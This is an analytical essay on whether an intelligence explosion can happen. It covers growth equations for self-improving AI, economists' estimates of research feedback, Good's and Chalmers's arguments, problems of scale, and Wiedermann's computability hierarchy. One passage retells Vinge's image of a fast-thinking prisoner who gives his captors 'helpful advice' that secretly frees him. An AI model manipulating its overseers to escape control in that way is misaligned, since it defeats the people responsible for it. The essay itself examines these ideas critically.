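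Yet Kendiukhov's own model depends on the human level of intelligence. Machine intelligence, A, grows at a rate proportional to the intelligence of the engineers who design the machines. While the engineers are human, with constant intelligence I, the equation is dA/dt = kIA and growth is exponential. Once A equals I, which is the weak singularity, machines become the engineers. The equation is then dA/dt = kA², which leads to a strong singularity. The date of the strong singularity therefore depends on when the weak one happens.

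To put numbers into the model, Kendiukhov measures machine intelligence by processor performance. He assumes that it doubles every eighteen months and that the brain has 100 times the power of a leading supercomputer of the time. Machines then catch up after about ten years, and the singular point comes just over two years later, around 2030. He treats this date as a lower bound, partly because equal computing power would not mean equal intelligence. In his model, if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence, growth is double exponential and the strong singularity never comes. Random fluctuations can also delay the explosion. In simulations with added noise, it came at widely different times, and in some runs not at all.

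### The returns parameter

Economists now use similar equations for AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. In the version that Ord describes, A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

The constant δ measures the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, and lower if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β is positive because each discovery makes the next one harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth is slower than exponential.

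Suppose AI systems do all the research, running on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the research those computers can do, so L is proportional to A. The equation becomes dA/dt = kA^(1+λ−β). This has the form dW/dt = W^a, which Kurzweil considered and rejected. It has a singular point if λ is greater than β.

Researchers usually express this condition with the returns parameter r = λ/β, which is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling total effort quadruples efficiency, which supplies more than enough AI labour for the next doubling of effort, and progress accelerates. If r is one half, the same doubling raises efficiency by only about 41%, and progress slows.

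In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, based on historical data. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back. They stress that the uncertainty is substantial. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and the evidence on whether this need would hold progress back is mixed.

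Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a different problem. In the standard equation, each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. That is implausible, because only so many useful research tasks can be done at once. A value of r estimated from thousands of human researchers may not hold for millions of AIs.

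### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the strength of the feedback while people still do much of the research. They measure it as the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when software efficiency rises by 1%. Growth fades if this figure is below 1% and is exponential if it is exactly 1%. Above 1%, there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up even without more staff or computing power. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time.

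Their condition for acceleration is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which they put at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. The second is the response of AI capabilities to software efficiency, which they put at about 6.5. They measure capability by the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. The third, the response of research effort to AI capabilities, is almost unknown, but it would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

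Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which matches a 9% gain compounded over 16 points. The economists think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, although the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

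This conclusion is fragile. The 9% is an average, and if the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have been 19% per point. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list a later estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if nothing else changed. But research inputs have probably grown faster too, which would raise it again. Two of the economists, in a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, called the calibration "very loose" and said that a substantial acceleration could not be ruled out.

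Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to a different simplification, that only the total amount of research labour matters. This would imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than a leading expert. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the research output per unit of computing on tasks that AI can do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Each has its own returns parameter, and both parameters must exceed 1. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves fast enough, a fixed stock of computers has to cover more and more tasks.

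Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the 95% intervals (0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52, respectively) both include values below 1. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* similarly gives a roughly 50% chance that software improvements alone would sustain acceleration, though that figure is a judgement rather than the output of a model.

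These estimates leave out the growth in resources that gave Kurzweil his double exponential. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes it, but in its model economic output pays for further research, so resources grow faster when technology does. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produced a singularity within six years. The same economists' *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that this calculation leaves out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do.

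### What the variables measure

In Kurzweil's equations, V is a computing rate per unit cost and W is knowledge about building computers. He makes V proportional to W and gives no separate way to measure W, so W is in effect V in different units. No variable stands for intelligence, and his multiples of human intelligence are therefore ratios of computing rates.

Many of the newer models have the same gap. Ord observes that if A is computational efficiency, the equation describes a "labour explosion", a huge increase in the amount of AI work, rather than an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues include capabilities, but add that AI could improve ever faster at optimising algorithms without a similar acceleration in its broader abilities.

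Putting intelligence into the equations would require a scale for it, and the shape of a growth curve depends on the scale. A singular point is more robust. It survives a change to a logarithmic scale, for example, because when a quantity becomes infinite its logarithm does too. But some changes of scale remove it. Ord's example is a machine whose average time between failures becomes infinite. On a scale of reliability, the same machine has reached 100%. In Tadepalli's model, the level of technology can become infinite at a finite date, but capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, only approaches 100%. An ordinal scale of intelligence fixes only the order of the levels, so an analyst could relabel every level with a number below 1. Kendiukhov's strong singularity then has no fixed meaning, but his weak one still does, provided that human intelligence has a place in the order.

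## What ranking of minds does the argument for an intelligence explosion need?

The growth equations assume that machines will improve machines, but they use different rates. The argument that an intelligence explosion will happen at all is older than most of these equations and uses almost no mathematics. It relies on comparisons between minds, so each step requires the ranking of minds to have some property.

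### Good's argument

An early version comes from an IBM research lecture. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, wrote that once a machine was "good enough", it could be put to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. The version that later writers quote is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has four steps:

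1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses every person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first three steps need no overall measure of intelligence. Good's definition compares the machine with humans at each activity separately and requires it to be better at all of them. This is a partial order, like ranking people by the languages they speak. The definition is stricter than the argument requires. A machine that surpassed everyone at mathematics and engineering but was a worse diplomat than the best human would not be ultraintelligent, yet it could presumably still design better machines. The 1959 version needs only a machine that is good enough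 at design.

There is a gap between the third and fourth steps, because one better machine is not an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers fills this gap in *The Singularity* (2010). If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then it can design a machine better than any that people can design, including itself. If the second machine is also a better designer than the first, it can design a third that is better still, and so on without end.

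Let D(x) be the level of the best machine that a mind at level x can design, and assume that D is higher for higher minds. The first machine's level is at most D(people). Its D is higher than D(people), so it can design a machine above its own level. The argument doesn't depend on the size of any step, so an ordinal scale is enough.

### Rising without arriving

An endless series of machines, each more intelligent than the last, may never reach superintelligence. Suppose the most intelligent person is at level 1, and the best machine that a mind at level x can design is at level D(x) = (x + 2)/2, halfway between x and 2. D then increases with x, as Good's reasoning requires. The machines reach levels 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, each above its designer but still below 2. If superintelligence starts at level 3, no machine in the series reaches it.

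On an ordinal scale, the shrinking steps have no meaning. If each label x in the series is replaced with 1/(2 − x), the numbers become 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the machines appear to double with every generation, though the machines and their order haven't changed. A mind at level 3 outranks them all under any labels that preserve the order. An ordinal ranking is therefore enough to ask whether some machine in the series outranks a given mind, which is the question that matters, but Good's premises don't answer it.

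The counterexample works only because there are infinitely many levels between 1 and 2. If a ranking had finitely many levels between people and superintelligence, a series that always rose would eventually reach superintelligence. But the assumption about D would then be harder to believe, because with few levels each step is large, and a machine just below a wide gap would have to design a successor above the gap in a single generation.

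### Faster, more numerous or better

Good's word "surpass" also does not specify in what way the machines are better. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, distinguished two ways. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like a human one that thinks faster. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his captors, and so has years of his own time to devise "helpful advice" that happens to set him free. "Strong superhumanity" is more than a faster human-equivalent mind. Vinge found it hard to say what it would be like, but he asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak kind.

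Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three kinds of superintelligence, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human could do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is especially good at tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, without necessarily being better or faster at the tasks people can do.

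Speed can be measured in time and a collective by its number of minds, but quality has no unit. The three categories also don't form a single ranking. A speed superintelligence finishes a century of human work in a day. A quality superintelligence that thinks at human speed can't match that, but it can do things the speed superintelligence can't. Neither ranks above the other unless someone decides how much each advantage counts.

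Chalmers stipulates that a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence. This rules out weak superhumanity, and Kurzweil's growth in computing rate counts only if it produces something besides speed. Chalmers is less strict in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years, and says it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog. He also grants that the line between speed and intelligence is not easy to draw. Vinge's accelerated dog suggests the opposite, that a huge gain in speed can leave a mind at the same level. Both intuitions are reasonable, because speed matters when minds are ranked by what they can do in a fixed time but not when they are ranked by what they can ever do.

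### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers restates Good's argument using three grades of machine. He assumes at first that some measure assigns an intelligence value to any system whatever.

| Grade | Chalmers's definition | What the ranking has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| AI | At least as intelligent as an average human | A way to compare machines with people |
| AI+ | More intelligent than the most intelligent human | A highest human position |
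| AI++ | At least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse | A way to compare distances, so at least an interval scale |

Chalmers's premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, lack of interest, deliberate prevention or anything else that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

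Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. Neither argument depends on a forecast of computing power. He thought in 2010 that software was the main bottleneck, and that hardware trends were therefore a poor guide to dates.

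The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that can easily be improved to give more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. This limit on emulation matters for Kurzweil, who in 2005 expected much of the software for machine intelligence to come from models of the brain. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible, and Chalmers expects that emulated brains would help people find an extendible method.

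Chalmers says that the rest of this step follows from the definition, but it does so only if the human range is narrow enough for the improvements to cross. AI starts at the average human and AI+ starts above the best one. An improved method yields a machine more intelligent than the last, but that machine could still be well inside the human range. Chess programs were beating ordinary players in the 1970s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. Chalmers would still count two decades as "soon after", but the delay depended on how wide the human range was compared with each improvement, and an ordinal scale doesn't measure widths.

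The third premise describes the explosion. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and uses δ for the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system counts as the next in the series only if it exceeds its creator's intelligence by at least δ. If every system in the series can produce the next, intelligence rises by at least δ with each new system until it reaches AI++.

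The minimum step rules out the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, because δ is 0.5 there and the second machine improves on the first by only 0.25. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases would reach a limit, and Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked δ. The reply is correct, but saying that one step is as large as another requires an interval scale, which Good's version did not need.

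### What "10 per cent more intelligent" means

Chalmers also describes improvement in percentages. In one example, a machine takes two years of its own time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and each successor does the same. Infinitely many generations then fit into four years, as in Solomonoff's model.

A percentage requires a ratio scale, and IQ is not one. Someone with an IQ of 110 scores 10% above the average only because test designers chose to set the average at 100 and the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) at 15. If they had chosen 500 and 100, the same person would score 567, which is 13% above average. The designers observe the share of the population that a person outscores and convert this rank into a point on a bell curve. This method also fails at very high scores because there are too few people to rank. An IQ of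 200 would correspond to about one person in 76 billion, and only about eight billion are alive. Eden similarly thinks that IQ becomes meaningless for minds orders of magnitude more intelligent than ours.

Intelligence grows much faster if each generation improves by a fixed percentage rather than a fixed amount. Chalmers suggests that AI++ might mean 100 times human intelligence. Starting from a human level of 1, steps of 0.1 take 990 generations to reach 100, while steps of 10% take 49. At two years per generation, 49 generations take 98 years. In Chalmers's example the process takes less than four years only because each machine is also twice as fast as its maker, so speed accounts for nearly all of the suddenness.

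Chalmers says that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails, so he restricts the argument to measures that agree well enough with our intuitions about intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be anthropocentric. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. This is a fair answer to Dennett, but intuition is a weak basis for choosing a scale. Most people would agree that Einstein was more intelligent than an average person and an average person more intelligent than a mouse, but they have no settled view about the ratio of the two gaps.

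### The proportionality thesis

The third premise also needs a reason to expect each machine to achieve a full step. Chalmers calls this reason the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis fails in the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, because a gain of 0.5 in the designer brings a gain of only 0.25 in what it can design. Chalmers wrote in 2012 that the success of his arguments may depend largely on this thesis and on the structure of the space of possible minds. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on these two issues.

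He regards diminishing returns as the most serious structural threat. A gain of 10% might lead to one of 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even over infinitely many generations, those gains would compound to only about 21%. Growth can also be too slow to matter even when it has no limit. If the gains were 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the generation number), intelligence would eventually pass every level, but doubling it would take about 620 generations and multiplying it by 100 would take more than 10¹⁹.

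Chalmers supports the thesis by arguing that small differences between designers can make large differences to what they design. His example is Turing, who was not so far above an average person in design ability but helped to create the computer, while the average person designs nothing important. The example shows that some products are out of reach below a certain level of ability, but not that a slightly better designer produces a proportionately more intelligent mind, since the computers of Turing's day were not very intelligent. Calling the difference between Turing and other people small also assumes a scale for measuring design ability.

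A teacher in the audience at Berkeley gave Chalmers a parody that shows how much depends on the thesis. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass all existing teachers. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The steps are the same as Good's, but hardly anyone would accept the conclusion. Chalmers points out that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the brain's capacity would eventually limit the gains. He adds that AI design may differ in these respects. If so, it differs because of facts about machines and design that Good's premises do not mention. Yudkowsky later recast Good's argument as a question about the returns on reinvesting cognitive ability, and described it as an open problem.

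### An explosion without a general measure

Many researchers doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, so Chalmers offers a version of the argument that doesn't assume it is. He replaces intelligence with two narrower capacities. G amplifies itself, as programming ability might, and H is one that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning.

A number G(x) measures each system's level of the first capacity. Chalmers writes G′(x) for the highest level of G in any system that x can create. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if it meets two conditions:

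- We can create a system with more of it than we have, so G′(us) > G(us).
- For any two later systems a and b in the series, if G(a) > G(b), then G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

Suppose the first machine we create has 1.1 times our programming ability. By the second condition, the best system it can create has at least 1.1 times the ability of the best system we can create. That is at least 1.1 times the first machine's own ability, since we created that machine. The same holds for the next machine, so ability grows by at least 10% a generation. H needs to follow G only loosely, in that for every level of H, some level of G guarantees it. Chalmers concludes that if nothing intervenes, both G and H will explode.

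This is a real gain, because nobody has to combine programming, diplomacy and music into one score, and the condition on H uses only order. But the condition on G still uses ratios, which depend on the numbers assigned. By Chalmers's definition, a set of numbers measures a capacity if it puts systems in the right order. The machines numbered 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on fail the condition on G, because the second is 1.5 times the first but the machine it creates is only about 1.17 times the one the first creates. Renumbered 1, 2, 4, 8, they pass. If no mind can exist at level 2 or above on the first scale, both sets of numbers measure the same capacity, which is self-amplifying by the second set but not by the first. G then "explodes" by the second set even though the machines are only approaching a ceiling.

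Chalmers mentions in passing that one might also require the numbers to match degrees of the capacity "in some formal or intuitive sense". That would solve the problem, but only by bringing back the ratio scale that the ordinal definition had avoided. A narrow capacity can sometimes provide such a scale. For example, the number of working programs a system writes in an hour has a true zero and a natural unit. But then the link between G and H becomes the difficulty, because a machine that writes a thousand times as many programs may be no better at anything else. Chalmers calls this link a substantive open question. He expects it to be stronger for science than for happiness, and he warns that abilities which go together in people may not go together in machines. As a partial remedy, he suggests that G need only increase a system's ability to create other systems with H, so a system that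 is excellent at programming but poor at diplomacy might still build one that is good at diplomacy.

### Is there enough room above people?

All these versions assume that minds can far exceed the human level. The computer scientist Paul Rosenbloom doubts this in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023). He defines three nested levels of intelligence. "Immediate" intelligence is choosing the best action here and now, "cumulative" intelligence adds learning throughout life, and "full-spectrum" intelligence adds language, awareness, collaboration and much else that people have. Each level is an ideal that actual minds only approximate, and a superhuman mind comes closer to it than people do. Rosenbloom defines an intelligence singularity as a series of superhuman machines in which each creates one that approximates the ideal better, and the percentage improvement never decreases.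 He is not convinced that there is enough "headroom" for this to continue beyond a small number of generations.

The number of possible generations depends on how close human intelligence is to the ideal. If it were halfway there, improvements of 10% could continue for seven generations, and the eighth would overshoot. If it were only 1% of the way, there would be room for 48 generations, ending at almost 100 times the human level. Rosenbloom gives no way to measure this fraction, so his doubt is hard to confirm or dismiss. His doubt also depends on measuring intelligence as a fraction of the ideal. If progress were measured by the remaining shortfall instead, a series of machines could halve its errors in every generation indefinitely.

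Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come close to an upper limit on intelligence, and in 2012 he added that the space of possible computations is vast. The point about evolution has some force, since nothing would make natural selection stop near the best possible mind, and it was limited to brains that fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts. The size of the space is weaker evidence, since there are also endlessly many possible programs for noughts and crosses, and none can play better than a skilled human.

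## Can levels of intelligence be defined by the problems a machine can solve?

Computer scientists can rank one type of machine above another if it can solve every problem the other can and at least one more. This ranking is a partial order. It doesn't depend on test scores, weights or intuitions about how Einstein compares with a mouse, and mathematicians settle questions about it by proof.

Wiedermann (2012), in *A computability argument against superintelligence*, applied this kind of ranking to minds. He found infinitely many levels, some above any human level, and argued that machines will never reach those higher levels through growing computing power. Both conclusions depend on his assumptions about minds as well as his proofs about machines.

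### Minds as machines

Wiedermann starts from computationalism, the belief that thinking is a kind of computation. His "cognitive systems" include people, machines, and people together with their equipment, so an astronomer using the Hubble telescope counts as one system.

A system of fixed size has only finitely many configurations. Wiedermann cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that a kilogram of matter occupying one litre can hold at most about 10³¹ bits, which gives it about 2^(10³¹) configurations. The standard model for such a system is an interactive finite transducer, which has a finite set of states and a table of rules. At each step it reads one symbol from its surroundings, and the table gives the symbol to output and the next state. A ticket machine works this way, with a state for each amount of money inserted so far. The input can go on for ever, and later input can depend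 on earlier output, as in a conversation.

Wiedermann's first thesis is that every finite cognitive system is equivalent to some interactive finite transducer. He calls it a thesis because "finite cognitive system" has no formal definition, so nobody can prove the equivalence. Someone could refute it, though, by designing a finite system that no transducer can match.

One fixed transducer can't represent a mind that keeps growing or a species that keeps evolving. Wiedermann represents these with an evolving automaton, an infinite sequence of transducers in which each takes over from the one before. *Lineages of Automata* (Verbaan, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2004) describes the handover in detail. Each automaton has some exit states, and when it enters one, the next automaton carries on from that same state, so information passes from each automaton to the next. Only one finite automaton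 runs at any time, but the sequence as a whole need not follow any rule that a program could compute. Wiedermann allows this on the grounds that evolutionary pressure, or a chance conversation, can change a mind in ways that have nothing to do with computability.

### One bit of advice

Wiedermann's other model of an evolving mind is the interactive Turing machine with advice. It reads an endless stream of input and can obtain an extra string of symbols, called the advice. The advice may depend on how many input symbols have arrived but not on what they were, and it need not be computable by any program.

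With advice, a machine can solve some problems that no Turing machine can solve alone. Number all possible programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let U be the set that contains a string of *n* strokes whenever program *n*, started without any input, eventually stops. For example, the string ||||| is in U if program 5 stops, and otherwise it isn't. No Turing machine can decide which strings are in U, because that would solve the halting problem. But a machine can decide this if it is given one bit of advice for each input length. The bit is 1 if the program with that number stops and 0 if it doesn't. The machine counts the strokes, looks up the bit for that length and outputs it, without running any of the programs.

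The list of bits exists mathematically, because each program either stops or runs for ever, but nobody knows how to obtain it. One of the bits would settle Goldbach's conjecture, since one of the numbered programs searches for a counterexample. All of the machine's added power comes from the list. *On the Executability of Interactive Computation* (2016) shows this by modelling the advice as a separate process that runs alongside the machine. If the advice were computable, an ordinary Turing machine could compute it and solve the same problems without help.

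There is only one string of strokes of each length, so one bit per length is enough for U. The general halting problem is harder, because many combinations of program and input have the same length. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, in *Non-Classical Turing Machines*, sketch a proof that advice can solve it too. The advice for length *n* describes the combination of that total length that runs longest before stopping. To find out whether another combination of the same length stops, the machine runs the two together, alternating steps. If the slowest one finishes first, the other will never finish. This advice is about *n* symbols long and settles every case of length *n*.

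With one bit of advice for each input length, a machine can decide any set of stroke strings, including sets far harder than the halting problem. If the advice could grow exponentially with the length of the input, it could include an answer for every possible input, and the machine could solve anything. Wiedermann therefore suggests allowing only advice that grows polynomially.

Evolving automata and advice machines are equally powerful. An advice machine can simulate a sequence of automata if its advice describes the current automaton. Conversely, each automaton in a sequence can have one state for every configuration the advice machine might be in after a given number of symbols, with the advice built into its table. Verbaan and colleagues proved this equivalence and worked out the resources the simulations need. The automata may need exponentially many states, because each extra bit of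 working memory doubles the number of configurations. Wiedermann takes the result to mean that evolution in hardware and evolution in software are equivalent.

### A hierarchy of memory

Verbaan and colleagues also proved that there is an infinite hierarchy of levels. They measure a sequence of automata by the number of states in each one. If one limit on the number of states is at least as large as another for every automaton in the sequence, and larger for at least one, then sequences within the larger limit can do everything that those within the smaller limit can, and more. Allowing one extra state in one automaton is therefore enough to create a new level.

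The proof relies on an automaton's limited memory. Verbaan and colleagues construct a task in which the correct output depends on which of, say, 50 possible messages came in earlier. An automaton with 49 states must end up in the same state for at least two of those messages. From then on it gives the same output for both, so it gets at least one wrong.

The levels are only partially ordered. For example, with an input alphabet of four symbols, one level allows every automaton in a sequence up to three states, while another allows the first automaton up to two and each later one up to four. Neither level is above the other, because sequences at each level can do something that those at the other can't.

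This ranking is well defined, and ordinary engineering can move a machine up it by adding memory, which adds states. But it ranks machines by something quite unlike intelligence. A device that repeats its input after a delay of a million bits needs at least 2^1,000,000 states. *1K ZX Chess*, published in 1982, played chess on a computer with one kilobyte of memory and fewer than 2^10,000 states. The delay device therefore needs far more states than the chess program.

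Even at the lowest level, where every automaton in the sequence has just one state, the sequence can output something that no Turing machine can, because each automaton can have one bit of an uncomputable list built into its table. But an automaton with one state remembers nothing of its input, so it can echo the symbol it is reading but can't do something as simple as repeat an earlier one.

In 2012 Wiedermann ranked systems by the amount of advice instead, and wrote that, roughly speaking, more advice lets a machine solve more problems. Verbaan and colleagues had listed a hierarchy for advice machines as an open problem in 2004, and Wiedermann cites their paper and Verbaan's 2006 doctoral thesis for the hierarchy. He adds that many of its levels correspond "formally (and approximately)" to human intelligence, with infinitely many above them. The existence of the levels is proved, but the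 proofs don't refer to people, so the claim that some levels are human is an assertion. That claim also puts humans at many levels, whereas Kurzweil's account requires a single human level.

### Sorting unsolvable problems

Wiedermann uses the arithmetical hierarchy to locate the human level more precisely. This hierarchy classifies problems by the logical form of the question. Each question has phrases of the form "there is" and "for every", followed by a condition that a program can check, such as "program *p* has stopped after *t* steps". A problem's level depends on how often the two kinds of phrase alternate.

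| Class | Form of the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | There is an *x* such that … | Does program *p* stop? (There is a number of steps after which it has stopped.) |
| Π1 | For every *x* … | Does program *p* run for ever? |
| Σ2 | There is an *x* such that for every *y* … | Does program *p* stop on only finitely many inputs? (There is a largest input on which it ever stops, or none at all.) |
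| Π2 | For every *x* there is a *y* such that … | Does program *p* stop on every input? |

The classes continue through Σ3, Σ4 and so on, and each Σ class contains problems that the one before it does not. The class Δ2 consists of the problems in both Σ2 and Π2. These are exactly the problems a Turing machine could solve if it could look up the answer to any halting question.

Δ2 is only part of Σ2. Whether a program stops on only finitely many inputs is a question in Σ2 but not in Δ2, so someone who could look up every halting answer would still have no general way to answer it. Wiedermann correctly describes Σ2 as containing the computations that are possible given the answers to the halting problem, but those computations make up only Δ2, which is smaller than Σ2, the class he chose as a limit on human intelligence.

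### Red and green states

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann devised the red-green Turing machine, which corresponds exactly to these classes. It is an ordinary Turing machine without a halting state, so it runs for ever, and each of its states is coloured red or green. Its answer is "yes" if, from some point on, it stays in green states.

To apply it to the halting problem, take any program, colour its halting state green and every other state red, and make the machine loop in the halting state instead of stopping. If the program would have stopped, the machine turns green and stays green. Otherwise it stays red for ever, so the colour it settles on always correctly shows whether the program halts.

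The question of whether a program *p* stops on only finitely many inputs needs more changes of colour. The machine runs *p* on more and more inputs, a few steps at a time. It stays green, but turns red for a moment each time *p* stops on a new input. These red flashes eventually end if *p* stops on only finitely many inputs, and continue forever if it stops on infinitely many.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call each switch of colour a mind change, and showed that a machine can solve more problems if it is allowed more mind changes. With one change, from red to green, it can handle "program A stops". With two, it can also handle "program A stops and program B doesn't", by turning green when A stops and red for good when B does. Without a fixed limit on the number of changes, red-green machines can give the right "yes" answers for exactly the problems in Σ2. If the machine must also settle on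 red whenever the answer is "no", they can handle exactly the problems in Δ2.

A laptop could run any of these programs, given enough memory. Red-green machines go beyond Turing machines only because of the rule for reading their answers. In the halting example, only a green state is conclusive. In the example with finitely many inputs, neither colour is ever conclusive. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen acknowledge that nobody can observe an infinite process in a finite time.

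Wiedermann thinks the model captures how people waver between accepting and rejecting an answer to a hard problem, and it does describe wavering quite well. But a mathematician cannot use the machine's rule to answer a question, because she doesn't know whether her latest change of mind will be her last.

### Is the human level at Σ2?

Wiedermann proposes, again as a thesis, that Σ2 is an upper bound on the power of human-level intelligence. He supports this with Penrose's suggestion that human minds might be able to decide Σ2 problems, and with the fact that several mathematical models of endless computation lead to the same class. The results about the models are theorems, but they would apply to people only if people were endless computations too.

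Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't establish where people are in the hierarchy, because Σ2 is only an upper bound, and one that also holds for a thermostat. To place humans above some type of machine, Wiedermann would need a problem that people can solve in general and the machine can't. He notes that people occasionally solve particular cases of problems that are unsolvable in general, but programs do too. A short program can recognise many endless loops, and for any single case there is a trivial program that prints the right answer.

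The step from advice machines to minds has a similar weakness. Wiedermann lists it as a proposition that cognitive systems are more powerful than Turing machines. The proposition follows from a theorem that advice machines are more powerful than Turing machines and a thesis that cognitive systems are equivalent to advice machines, so it is no more certain than the thesis. He also gives a good reason to doubt the thesis. A biologist may model a bacterium as a Turing machine, he writes, but may not conclude that the bacterium has a Turing machine's power, since it has no unlimited tape. He complains that this mistake is often made about the brain in the AI literature. By the same rule, we can't conclude that people have uncomputable advice because a model of them does. A human brain has a fixed size and lasts for about two and a half billion seconds, so by his own first thesis it is equivalent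 to a finite transducer.

Wiedermann partly answers this, because his systems can also be communities. He describes mathematicians recombining known results, sometimes for generations, until someone happens to have all the pieces needed for a proof. No fixed method produces every such proof, and the community's stock of knowledge has no fixed limit. This account of mathematics is believable, but it doesn't require anything beyond a Turing machine. A computer that searched through all possible proofs in order would eventually find any that exists, although it might take far longer than the mathematicians.

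### Busy beavers

Wiedermann's case against Kurzweil's kind of growth uses the busy beaver problem. The problem is to find the largest number of steps that a two-symbol Turing machine with a given number of states can take before it stops, if it starts with an empty tape. The answers for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

When Wiedermann wrote, the record for five states was 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had shown that it was the maximum. In 2024, a group of mostly amateur researchers called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that it is. A five-state machine's rule table has ten entries with 21 choices for each, so there are about 17 trillion such machines, and the group had to account for all of them. They checked the proof with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

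Wiedermann gave a lower bound of 10²⁸⁷⁹ steps for six states. In June 2025 a contributor known as mxdys raised it to 2↑↑↑5, in a notation for numbers too large for ordinary exponents. With two arrows, 2↑↑4 means a tower of four twos, 2^(2^(2^2)), which is 65,536. The number 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of twos whose height is a tower of 65,536 twos. This is far more than the bound Wiedermann quoted for ten states, a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes.

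No computable function grows as fast as the busy beaver numbers. Suppose a program could calculate, for every *n*, some number at least as large as the *n*th busy beaver number. To find out whether a machine with *n* states ever stops, one could run it for that many steps. If it was still running, it would never stop, because every *n*-state machine that stops would have done so by then. This would solve the halting problem, so the program can't exist.

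Kurzweil's forecasts are computable functions, so the busy beaver numbers eventually grow faster than they do. His formula for computing power per $1,000 already overstates real hardware, but if it held for ever, it would reach 10²⁸⁷⁹ calculations per second, enough for Wiedermann's six-state bound, in about 2405. It would reach the six-state bound from 2025 in a year whose number is itself a tower of twos, only about two levels shorter than the bound. Wiedermann concludes that no computable growth, exponential or otherwise, can keep up, and that AI therefore can't make substantial progress towards the "interesting" levels above the human one.

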